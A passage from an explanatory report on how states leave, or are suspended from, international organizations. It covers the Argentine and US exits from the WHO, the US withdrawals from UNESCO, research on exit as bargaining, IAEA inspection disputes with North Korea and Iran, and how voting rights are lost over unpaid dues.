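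Under Article 54, a state can also withdraw with the consent of all the parties. If the Assembly had agreed by consensus to recognize Argentina's exit, Argentina could have argued that it had that consent, whether or not Article 56 gave it a right to withdraw.

Critics inside Argentina also object that President Javier Milei's government decided to leave without asking Congress, even though the country joined in 1948 through an act of Congress, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026). The High Court in Pretoria accepted a similar argument when it struck down South Africa's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. Even if an Argentine court agreed, the government would have to tell the WHO that it was retracting its notice, or at least that it no longer relied on it.

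### What the members decided

The Executive Board discussed both cases in February 2026 but could not agree on a recommendation. Israel was the only member to comment on the American withdrawal, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Argentina and Israel proposed that the Assembly recognize Argentina's exit as effective from 17 March. Australia and Switzerland were among the governments that wanted more legal analysis first, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina says its not withdrawing from Pan American Health Organization*.

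The Assembly dealt with the United States through its routine resolution on unpaid dues. On 21 May a committee of all member states agreed, without debate, to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the country's arrears remained unpaid. Nine other countries received the same warning.

Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called this decision consequential. He thought it showed that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal, because the United States had not met the terms it set for itself in 1948. His reading makes sense, since the Assembly has no reason to suspend the vote of a state that has left. But the members did not discuss or vote on the American notice. They may just have approved a list of debtors the Secretariat had prepared, and a later Assembly could still treat the question as open.

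The members did argue about Argentina the following day. Paraguay wanted the Assembly to recognize the exit formally, while Norway led a group, including Germany, that wanted to avoid deciding. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that Norway and Paraguay agreed on a text after hours of negotiation on the assembly floor, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. *Ninguna otra medida* (Czubaj, 2026) reproduced a draft in Spanish with the words recognizing the exit struck out.

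The Assembly's final resolution "noted" Argentina's communication and the date on which Argentina said it would leave. The Assembly resolved that the WHO "will always welcome the Argentine Republic's full co-operation" but that "it is not considered that any further action at this stage is desirable". The wording comes from the 1950 resolution on the Soviet bloc.

People have described this result in opposite ways. Pablo Quirno, by then Argentina's foreign minister, said it confirmed that the country's decision was legally valid, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *World Health Organization members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). The Petrie-Flom Center's article opposes the withdrawal but also describes the Assembly as "formally" acknowledging it. A campaign group opposed to the exit claimed in the headline of the People's Health Movement's *Argentina at the WHA79* (2026) that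 the Assembly had rejected the withdrawal.

The text supports none of these versions. In UN usage, to "note" something is neither to approve nor to disapprove of it, as the UN General Assembly has stated in a decision. Paraguay had asked the members to recognize the exit, but they removed that wording. They also declined to call the exit invalid, although Tedros had advised them to treat it as ineffective. The WHO's own summary, *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, reports only that the World Health Assembly "took note".

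Burci thought the ambiguity was intentional, because the members disagreed about whether Argentina had a right to leave. He expected the UN to go on listing both Argentina and the United States as members. This has the advantage that a later Argentine government can come back without applying and no other state can cite the case as a precedent for a lawful exit.

But the members also left practical matters unsettled, such as whether Argentina owes dues for 2026. Czubaj put its unpaid dues at $8,256,810, or two years' worth at the $4.1 million a year it owed for 2024 and 2025. Think Global Health warned before the Assembly met that an unresolved case might encourage other governments to try the same thing. At the February Board meeting, Israel's representative had said that strong public voices in Israel were calling for it to leave too. By deciding that no further action was desirable, the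 Assembly for now passed up the chance to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

### The cost to the WHO

American funding stopped in early 2025, whatever the legal position. The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and has since lost 2,371, about a quarter, through layoffs and voluntary departures, according to internal figures that Reuters obtained. 林 (2026) cites those figures in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, and adds that headquarters merged its 76 departments into 34.

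The withdrawal does not account for all of the $1.1 billion that the WHO cut from its budget plans, since other governments also reduced their contributions. Using WHO data up to December 2025, the Petrie-Flom Center's article puts American contributions at $751.5 million and Argentina's at $8.3 million. The Argentine figure matches the dues that Czubaj lists as unpaid, so the data seem to include money that the WHO billed but never received. If so, the United States gave about $490 million, though even $751.5 million is well short of the cut.

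The unpaid dues (assessed contributions) hurt the WHO more than their size suggests, because it can spend dues where it thinks best. *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (WHO, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the organization was collecting dues more slowly and relying more on voluntary money tied to particular uses. In planning dues for 2026–27, the WHO classed the American share of 22 percent as an "amount at risk" and calculated what it would have without it. It was sensible to keep billing the United States as a member without counting on the money.

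China is now the largest assessed contributor, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025. In May 2025, it promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. 林 reported that there was no record of any specific payment seventeen months later.

### Argentina's other health organization

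Argentina considers that it has left the WHO, but it remains a member of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). PAHO is 46 years older than the WHO and has its own legal personality, budget and governing bodies. Under a 1949 agreement, it also serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas. No state had previously tried to belong to PAHO without belonging to the WHO, so there is no precedent for whether Argentina may vote when PAHO meets as a WHO regional body.

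Argentina has a clear reason to stay in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Its health minister, Mario Lugones, said the country would keep buying vaccines and medicines through PAHO's Revolving Fund and Strategic Fund, which pool many countries' orders. In September 2026 PAHO still counted Argentina as a member and had an active office in Buenos Aires, according to Perfil's *Argentina fuera de la OMS* (2026).

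Early in 2026 a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port reported a cluster of cases of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. Think Global Health argued that it was unclear whether Argentina should notify the WHO or PAHO. Kranawetter said that the WHO had worked very closely with Argentina on the outbreak. The doubt about Argentina's membership does not seem to have stopped the two from cooperating, though a single outbreak is limited evidence.

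### Since May 2026

Neither government has moved towards returning. In October 2026, the United States, Argentina and Israel cast the only votes against a non-binding UN declaration on preventing pandemics, which 153 countries supported (La Nación, *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU*, 2026). Paraguay, which had pressed the Assembly to recognize Argentina's exit, abstained. Leaving the WHO does not affect a state's vote in the United Nations.

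The next fixed date is May 2027, when the United States will lose its vote in the Assembly unless it has paid. A later American government could probably return without applying for admission, as the Soviet-bloc states did, but it might not be allowed to settle its debt with a token payment as they were. Their payments covered years when they had been inactive, while the American debt includes the dues for 2024, when the United States was still taking part in the WHO and had not given notice of withdrawal.

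## What does a state gain or lose by leaving?

A state that leaves an international organization saves its dues and stops sharing responsibility for decisions it dislikes. But it gives up its vote, its posts and much of its say over rules that other states will keep making. The United States has a long record of facing this trade-off with UNESCO, which it has decided to leave three times and rejoined twice.

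| Exit | Main complaints | American share | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1984 | Political bias, hostility to a free press and free markets, budget growth | 25 percent of assessed contributions | October 2003 |
| 31 December 2018 | Arrears, lack of reform, bias against Israel | 22 percent of assessed contributions, unpaid since 2011 | July 2023 |
| Due on 31 December 2026 | "Divisive" causes, the UN's development goals, Palestinian membership | About 8 percent of the budget | |

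The 8 percent is not comparable with the other two figures because it seems to be a share of UNESCO's whole budget, including voluntary gifts. The American contribution for 2025 was about $75 million, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025).

### The exit of 1984

The Reagan administration gave notice on 28 December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and US membership ended a year later. McHugh (2003) described the dispute in *UNESCO Membership*, a report for Congress. In the 1970s developing countries had complained that a few rich countries produced most of the world's news, and UNESCO took up their call for a "new world information and communication order". Western governments agreed that coverage was unbalanced, but feared that UNESCO would license journalists, which it never did. Congress had already passed a law to withhold American dues if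 UNESCO adopted licensing or compulsory codes for the press.

The dispute over the budget was about control as much as money. In 1983 the United States and five allies proposed a budget of $360.6 million for the next two years. The General Conference, UNESCO's plenary, approved $374.4 million, less than 4 percent more, and only the United States voted against it. But the smaller contributors could outvote the larger ones. When members set a growth target a year earlier, the countries that opposed it or abstained were paying 85 percent of the dues, according to the State Department.

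UNESCO tried to persuade the United States to stay during the notice year. The director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, offered to delegate some hiring and set up working groups on budgeting and management. The Executive Board formed a committee on reform and recommended a budget without growth. A monitoring panel appointed by the State Department reported concrete steps but no substantial change, and the administration refused to postpone its exit. Britain gave notice in December 1984. It acknowledged some progress but listed nine areas where it wanted more, and left at the end of 1985.

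After leaving UNESCO, the United States kept an observer mission in Paris, sent observers to the organization's main meetings and joined some programmes voluntarily. The State Department planned to spend $47 million on similar work through 18 other agencies. The National Academy of Sciences warned that no single body could replace UNESCO in science. By 1990–91 the United States was giving UNESCO about $4 million, mainly for scientific programmes.

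### Did the exit produce the reforms?

The American withdrawal almost certainly cut UNESCO's budget. *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, reports that the regular budget shrank by 14.3 percent a year in real terms in 1986–87, or about 27 percent over the two years. That is slightly more than the American share, but Britain and Singapore had left too. The remaining members evidently chose not to make up the lost dues.

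The link between the United States' withdrawal and better management at UNESCO is weaker. The auditors found very little reform until the members elected a new director-general, Federico Mayor, in November 1987, almost three years after the United States left. Conahan (1992), in *UNESCO Management Reforms Since the United States Withdrawal*, gave Congress a dated list of the changes. Four, on planning, evaluation and budgeting, began in 1986 under Mayor's predecessor, M'Bow, but most date from 1988 or later. By 1991 UNESCO had cut its activities from 2,041 to 1,354 and had begun to appraise staff on their work. Nearly three-quarters of the staff worked in Paris, as in 1984.

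The exit could still deserve some indirect credit if the members replaced M'Bow partly to win the United States back. An American panel had concluded that significant change would not happen under him. But because the United States had left, it had no vote in the election that mattered most to its demands. The Cold War was also easing, and in 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted that his country was responsible for an "exaggerated ideological approach" that had damaged tolerance in UNESCO.

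An earlier dispute suggests that the United States could have won concessions from UNESCO without leaving. In 1974 the General Conference passed three resolutions condemning Israel, and Congress stopped paying US dues. In 1976 Congress paid $3.5 million, the minimum needed to keep the American vote. That year the members let Israel join UNESCO's European group, which ended Israel's isolation, although two of the resolutions remained in force. The United States resumed full payment and had paid its arrears by 1978.

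On balance, the exit explains most of the budget cut and perhaps some of the management reform, but the change of director-general probably mattered more to the reform. The savings did not last. GAO, using a different calculation, found in *Status of Reforms and Budgets of the United Nations Educational, Scientific* (2003) that the regular budget for 2000–01 was almost as large in real terms as that for 1984–85, and that voluntary funds had grown eightfold. UNESCO's own auditors found breaches of hiring rules and weak financial controls in the late 1990s. A new director-general, Koichiro Matsuura, then cut the staff by a quarter and abolished half of the senior posts.

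Reform did not bring the United States back to UNESCO quickly. The State Department recommended returning in 1993, but in 1995 President Bill Clinton told UNESCO that it had made great progress but that the American budget did not allow a return. President George W. Bush announced the return in September 2002, in a speech seeking the UN's support over Iraq. A state that leaves to force reforms cannot easily promise that a later government will reward them by returning, so the organization has less reason to make them.

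The United States lost little formal standing through its long absence from UNESCO. It rejoined on 1 October 2003 with a 22 percent share of the dues and won a seat on the Executive Board nine days later.

### Palestinian membership and the later exits

In October 2011 UNESCO's General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Two American laws from the 1990s then stopped all US funding to the organization. The laws bar payments to UN bodies that admit the Palestine Liberation Organization, or that give full membership as a state to a group without the recognized attributes of statehood, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. Barack Obama's administration opposed the admission but asked Congress for power to waive the ban, which Congress did not grant.

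When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, US laws barring funds to UN agencies that did so forced the United States to stop paying about $80 million a year. In November 2013 it lost its vote in the General Conference. The laws were in effect a threat to cut funding, but most members voted to admit Palestine anyway. Because the ban was automatic, the president could not use the money to bargain over anything else.

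The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017 that the United States would leave UNESCO. It cited growing US arrears, by then more than $550 million, the need for fundamental reform and continuing bias against Israel. Three months earlier, UNESCO had listed the Old City of Hebron as a World Heritage site and associated it with Palestine. UNESCO lost no income when the exit took effect at the end of 2018, because the United States had already stopped paying its dues. The United States already could not use its vote, so the main effect of leaving was to stop its debt from growing.

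UNESCO adapted to the loss of American money. Audrey Azoulay, director-general from 2017, sought new donors, and private contributions doubled between 2018 and 2025, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The French Foreign Ministry, in *United Nations* (2025), credited her reforms with strengthening consensus among the members, though Azoulay is a former French minister. Cottiero and Haggard noted in *Here We Go Again* (2025) that China was the largest contributor to the regular budget by 2020. They think American disengagement helped China gain influence, including over UNESCO's guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in schools.

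Joe Biden's administration rejoined UNESCO in 2023, partly because of China's growing role there. The administration also recognized improvements in UNESCO's management and finances. Congress had made the return possible in December 2022 by allowing the president to waive the funding ban. The United States had again returned after a change of government, but this time UNESCO had made no concession on Palestine, the issue that had led to the loss of US funding.

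The second Trump administration gave notice in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural* (Bruce, 2025), the State Department's spokesperson objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and Palestinian membership. UNESCO could satisfy the last complaint only by removing a member. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general, said that the organization had prepared for the exit and was better protected, but also spoke of "inevitably reduced resources" (The National, 2025). She had an incentive to sound confident, but the figures mostly support her, and an organization that has already replaced a donor's funding has less to fear when that donor leaves again.

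The United States will lose its vote and its part in choosing UNESCO's programmes and leaders. The Brookings article also lists tsunami warnings, education statistics and research networks among the benefits of membership. The United States may keep some of these benefits, as it kept some programmes after 1984. Leaving UNESCO does not by itself take a state out of the World Heritage Convention, which is a separate treaty.

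### How often does exit work?

The UNESCO exits involve one powerful state, so they may not be typical. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied exits by 198 states from 534 organizations. They counted only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They searched news databases for exits since 1914, checked archives and other sources, and combined statistical tests with six case studies based largely on interviews and fieldwork.

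They found 488 exits up to 2022. About 80 percent, 387 in all, were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions. That makes between three and four withdrawals a year across all the organizations, with peaks around the Second World War and the early Cold War but no lasting rise. About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organization, according to their policy brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*

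These numbers probably leave out some quiet departures from small technical bodies that newspapers missed, especially early in the period. States that left recently have had less time to return, so the share that eventually return could be higher. The data stop in 2022, so they do not include the American exits of the second Trump administration.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that exit is usually a form of bargaining. A state tries to change an organization from within and, when this fails, threatens to leave. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less leverage later. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on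 which countries deliver each other's mail, but it withdrew the notice after winning better terms.

The Postal Union is a good example because the United States wanted a specific change, the other members could agree to it, and all of them would have suffered from a breakdown. Leaving the International Whaling Commission has had more mixed results. The Netherlands left in 1959 over whaling quotas and returned in 1962 after the quotas changed. After failing for years to end the 1982 ban on commercial whaling, Japan announced in 2018 that it was leaving, and it has not returned.

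Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often exit wins change. In their brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform. In a conference paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they are a little more hopeful and say that members often adapt when a withdrawal is about reform. The claims are compatible if most of the adaptations are small. Any estimate would depend on how researchers treated cases like UNESCO, which reformed slowly and for several reasons.

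A return is also poor evidence that a state got what it wanted, since it may only reflect an election at home. Other exits had little to do with bargaining. Canada left several organizations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, mainly to save money. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them following military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret these three exits as an effort to save face.

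Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's book reports three disadvantages for states that leave international organizations. Firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade them, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them, and they are less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) suggest that membership works as a commitment, so a state that drops it looks less likely to keep its other promises.

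This is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. According to the study, states that leave tend to be drifting away from other members and losing power, and either trend could lower a state's risk rating or its chances in an election. The losses also vary by state. The United States, for example, has a permanent seat on the Security Council and doesn't need to win election to it.

### The order to leave 66 bodies

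On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them connected to the United Nations. The order followed a review of American membership in such bodies that he began in February 2025. If exit is usually a way of bargaining, one would expect the order to contain demands that the organizations could meet, and to include bodies whose other members would concede a lot to keep the United States.

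The United States gains and loses little by leaving the bodies on its withdrawal list. The memorandum told departments to leave as soon as possible and set no conditions for staying. In their policy brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the list names only a handful of the about 90 formal international organizations to which the United States belongs, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. The list also includes the United Nations University, which published the brief. The United States cannot withdraw from the university because it has no member states.

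Trump did not order an exit from the UN itself, where the United States has a Security Council veto, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this an à la carte approach. They point out that the administration could still reverse some withdrawals during the notice periods, perhaps after successful negotiations. But a government that keeps the organizations it can influence and drops the ones it cannot is mostly choosing among memberships rather than negotiating. Their finding that states leave when their preferences diverge from those of other members fits the order better than their claim that leaving is a way to negotiate.

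The United States seems to have bargained harder inside the UN, where it has delayed or withheld dues. At the end of April 2026, members together owed about $2.8 billion to the UN's regular budget, which was $3.45 billion for the year, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. In June, Jeff Bartos, an American ambassador to the UN, said the organization had cut $570 million and 2,900 posts (Lachter, 2026, *Jeff Bartos says UN reform is no longer an 'oxymoron'*).

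Bartos had an interest in claiming success, and all 193 members took part in the decision. Even so, the cuts suggest that a large contributor can win more by withholding money while remaining a member than by leaving. The exits from smaller bodies may have helped by making the other members take American threats more seriously, but it is too early to separate that effect from the effect of the cash shortage.

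### Leaving to escape inspection

Most exits concern money, policy or status, but a state may leave an inspection agency to hide what it is doing from other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. North Korea is the only country to have left the agency during a dispute over inspections.

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting the inspectors take the samples they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive council, suspended the Agency's technical aid to North Korea except for medical projects. Three days later North Korea gave notice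 that it was leaving the Agency.

Under Article XVIII of the Agency's statute, a member can withdraw by writing to the depositary, the US government, without giving a reason or waiting for a notice period. It still owes its dues for that year and remains bound by agreements it has made for Agency projects.

When North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency, it gave up its vote and any future claim to technical aid, but it gained no sound legal ground for refusing inspections. The duty to accept inspections comes mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a separate safeguards agreement with the Agency. That agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the treaty. The Agency therefore held that North Korea still had to admit its inspectors, though North Korea disagreed.

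North Korea was able to limit inspections and still negotiate. In October 1994, after leaving the International Atomic Energy Agency, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The prospect of a North Korean bomb probably did much more to win this deal than its departure from the Agency. The Agency's inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after its disputed exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that exit was valid, it ended the main safeguards agreement, although older agreements on particular reactors or materials can outlast a state's membership of the treaty.

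Iran has restricted inspections without leaving either the Agency or the treaty. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran formally suspended cooperation with the Agency the following month. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that by November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the sites the attacks had not hit (IAEA 2025). Further attacks followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

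A year later, on 18 November 2026, Grossi said that the Agency was inspecting only the Bushehr power plant. It could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had held before the first attacks, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026). The Agency had estimated that this was enough for up to ten nuclear weapons, according to Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año*. Iran denies that it wants to build any.

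Iran's mission in Vienna told the Board in a November note that it had not suspended its safeguards obligations but could not carry them out normally while under threat. In the note, which IRIB News' *ایران* (2026) published, the mission argued that Iran's safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. It also feared that the United States, a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and use it to plan more attacks.

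The fear is reasonable, given that two states have bombed sites under Agency safeguards, but it does not fully explain Iran's conditions. In June 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out inspections until a final agreement with the United States and an end to sanctions, according to *IAEA Chief Hopes to Inspect Iran Nuclear Sites Soon* (2026). By November Iran also wanted a permanent end to the war and the release of its frozen assets, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reported. Sanctions relief would not make inspectors' findings less useful to an attacker, so Iran is evidently withholding access to bargain as well as to protect itself.

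Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Grossi called this a sovereign decision but an unwise one. Leaving would end the main safeguards agreement, so Iran would no longer have to explain why it was keeping inspectors out. But leaving would also make Iran's claim to have a peaceful programme harder to believe, and could provoke another attack. For now Iran can refuse most inspections while it remains a member, so it has less to gain from leaving.

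## When can an organization suspend or expel a member?

An organization can suspend or expel a member only as far as its constituent instrument allows. Most instruments let the other members take away a member's vote for unpaid dues. Many also allow suspension for bad conduct, and some allow expulsion. The required majorities differ, and in the United Nations a single permanent member of the Security Council can block either penalty. Even an available penalty may not solve the problem. For example, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency could suspend Iran by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommended it, but that would not get inspectors back into Iran's nuclear sites.

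### Unpaid dues

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the total of its contributions for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let it vote if it failed to pay because of conditions beyond its control. Under UNESCO's constitution, a member cannot vote in the General Conference or join the Executive Board if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the year before. UNESCO can make the same exception.

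The WHO's Assembly may suspend a member in arrears but does not have to. In practice it follows a 1988 resolution, according to WHO's *Status of collection of assessed contributions* (2022). The threshold is the same as the UN's, but the Assembly has to decide on each debtor, and it normally gives a year's warning before a suspension begins.

Suppose a state owes each of the three organizations $10 million a year and stops paying at the beginning of 2025:

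| Organization | When it loses its vote | Payment that restores the vote |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1 January 2027 | $1 |
| UNESCO | General Conference of late 2027 | $10 million |
| WHO | May 2028 | Just over $10 million |

On 1 January 2027 the state owes the UN $20 million for 2025 and 2026, which is exactly the threshold, so paying one dollar would bring it below. But on 1 January 2028 its unpaid dues for 2027 are added to its arrears, and it must pay $10 million to get back under $20 million. A state can therefore stay almost two years behind indefinitely, as long as it pays one year's dues every year.

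UNESCO also counts the current year's dues, so by late 2027 the state owes it $30 million, and the threshold is $20 million. If the state pays $10 million, it may vote, because the rule applies only to a debt above the threshold. The WHO's Assembly would notice the $20 million debt in May 2027 and warn the state. When the suspension began a year later, the state would owe $30 million and would have to reduce its debt to less than $20 million to end the suspension.

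Four members owed the UN enough to lose their General Assembly vote, and *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025) lists the minimum each had to pay. Venezuela needed about $115.6 million, while Bolivia, Sao Tome and Principe and Afghanistan each needed less than $800,000. The following month the Assembly let Bolivia and Sao Tome vote until the end of its session but refused Afghanistan for the second year running, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. Afghanistan's representative blamed the Taliban for the country's failure to pay. He speaks for the government that the Taliban overthrew in 2021. That government still holds the UN seat but collects no taxes, and the Taliban, who do collect them, have no seat to protect by paying.

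UN members have avoided applying Article 19 to a great power, even though the rule looks automatic. In January 2026 the UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric said that the secretary-general does not decide whether a debtor loses its vote because the Charter already determines this (China Daily, 2026). But in the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, and by late 1964 its debt had reached the threshold. The United States insisted that it lose its vote. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went through almost its whole session without voting, and in August 1965 the United States dropped its demand.

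The United States came close to losing its vote in 2026. In May the UN said the country owed more than $4 billion, about half of it for peacekeeping. In August Eugene Chen, a former UN official, warned that without further payments it would probably lose its vote in January (NDTV's *US Plans To Repay $725 Million*). The United States paid $725 million in September, along with $102 million for peacekeeping, and the UN said the US vote was safe for 2027 (Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN*). The country still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget.

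This suggests that even a very powerful member will pay something to keep its vote, although an American official had said that payments depended on further UN reforms. Writing as casquebleu in 2025, Chen had thought a payment large enough to keep the vote highly unlikely (*Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*). He also noted that Article 19 does not affect the Security Council, so the United States would have kept its veto. For the same reason, an analyst in GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* called the penalty more symbolic than practical.

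The WHO's lists of debtors give a better idea of how well the penalty works. Sixteen members had no vote when its Assembly opened in May 2021, and by the end of the year five of them had paid enough to recover it. Of the other eleven, six were also without a vote in May 2026: Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Yemen. Most of these countries have been at war, and their governments don't have the money to pay, so taking away their vote won't get the debts paid.

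A small state can also fall too far behind on its dues to catch up. At the end of 2020 the Comoros owed the WHO $407,865, although its dues were $4,790 a year. It would have had to pay about $398,000, or 83 years' dues, to regain its vote. The WHO lets members reschedule such debts, and in October 2021 seven of the twelve members with repayment plans were keeping to them.

The threat of suspension seems to work better on governments that have the money and want the vote. Iran owed the WHO $3.29 million before the 2026 Assembly and paid enough to avoid suspension, as Health Policy Watch reported. The same resolution warned the United States, which considers itself to have already left the WHO and so has little reason to care. A state that can pay may also refuse on principle, as the United States and Israel did before they lost their UNESCO votes in 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch's *US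 Loses Its Vote At UNESCO For Failing To Pay Dues* (2013)).

### Armenia and the Collective Security Treaty Organization

Armenia lost its vote in the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance of former Soviet states, on 11 November 2026 because it had not paid its dues since 2024. The alliance's leaders, meeting in Moscow, also took away its right to nominate people for senior posts, according to Xinhua's *Armenia loses voting rights in Russia-led security alliance over unpaid membership dues* (2026). Armenia keeps its right to collective defence.

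The CSTO's rule is stricter than the UN's. Under Article 25 of its charter, quoted in 1news.az's *Old alliances and a new reality*, the suspension lasts until the member has repaid its whole debt. Losing the vote also matters more in the CSTO, because under Article 12 of the *Charter of the Collective Security Treaty Organization* (2002), members decide all non-procedural matters by consensus, so each in effect has a veto.

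Armenia had already stopped using its veto. It froze its participation in 2024, after Azerbaijan took control of Nagorno-Karabakh and the ethnic Armenians there fled. According to Meduza's *Russia-led military alliance strips Armenia of voting rights* (2026), Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, has said that he would "be glad" if the alliance expelled Armenia, because Armenia would then not have to decide whether to leave. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that the alliance would not expel Armenia and that Armenia should withdraw if it was dissatisfied.

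According to Alpha News' *CSTO to consider situation over Armenia’s failure to pay dues*, the CSTO's leaders may suspend or expel a member that fails to comply with the charter, and they don't count that member's vote. 1news.az seems to be mistaken in stating that the charter has no procedure for expulsion. Russia evidently prefers not to suspend or expel Armenia. Pashinyan would like Russia to take responsibility for the break, while Russia probably hopes that a later Armenian government will pay the debt and return.

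### Suspension for conduct

Under Article 5 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter II*, the General Assembly can suspend all of a member's rights only if the Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against that member and then recommends the suspension. Each of the five permanent members can veto either step, so it can protect itself or any other state from suspension.

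The UN has never suspended a member under Article 5. The United Nations' *Articles 5 and 6*, part of its official record of how it has applied the Charter, notes that no question about either article came up in one recent period. The veto is the main reason, but not the only one. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Libya and North Korea without a veto, yet the UN did not suspend them. Sanctions hurt a government more than losing a seat does, and the other members usually want to be able to talk to a government they are trying to change.

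The veto also protects states in UNESCO. Under Article II of its constitution, UNESCO suspends a member if the UN has suspended it and asks UNESCO to do the same, and a state that the UN expels automatically loses its UNESCO membership. The constitution has no other procedure for removing a member, so UNESCO cannot meet the American demand over Palestine, which the UN cannot expel because it is not a UN member.

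The WHO has more freedom because its Assembly can suspend a member for reasons other than debt. In 1964 it used this power to suspend South Africa's vote over apartheid. A year later it adopted an amendment that would let it suspend or exclude a member for deliberate racial discrimination, but too few members have accepted the amendment for it to come into force.

The UN can also suspend a state from one of its smaller bodies without involving the Security Council. The General Assembly elects the 47 members of the Human Rights Council, and the 2006 resolution that created the council allows the Assembly to suspend a member for gross and systematic violations of human rights. Suspension requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

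The Assembly suspended Libya without a vote on 1 March 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters and rebels. Libya's own diplomats in New York had turned against him. In November, a month after his death, the Assembly restored Libya's rights by 123 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. The suspension probably did little to bring that about, since a civil war and a NATO bombing campaign had removed his government.

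Russia's suspension on 7 April 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine and the killings at Bucha, was much more contentious. The vote was 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions. The motion needed only 78 votes, but 93 is less than half of the UN's 193 members, and the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Human Rights Council. It kept its seat and veto on the Security Council and continued the war.

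The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave Syria a chance to avoid suspension. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites where it had made the ones used in the attacks. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the plenary suspended it by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

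Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Executive Council and its right to hold office in the OPCW, but kept all its duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is a sensible way to discipline a member of an arms control treaty, because expelling Syria would have released it from inspection. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not give a full account of its weapons, and inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

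### Losing elections

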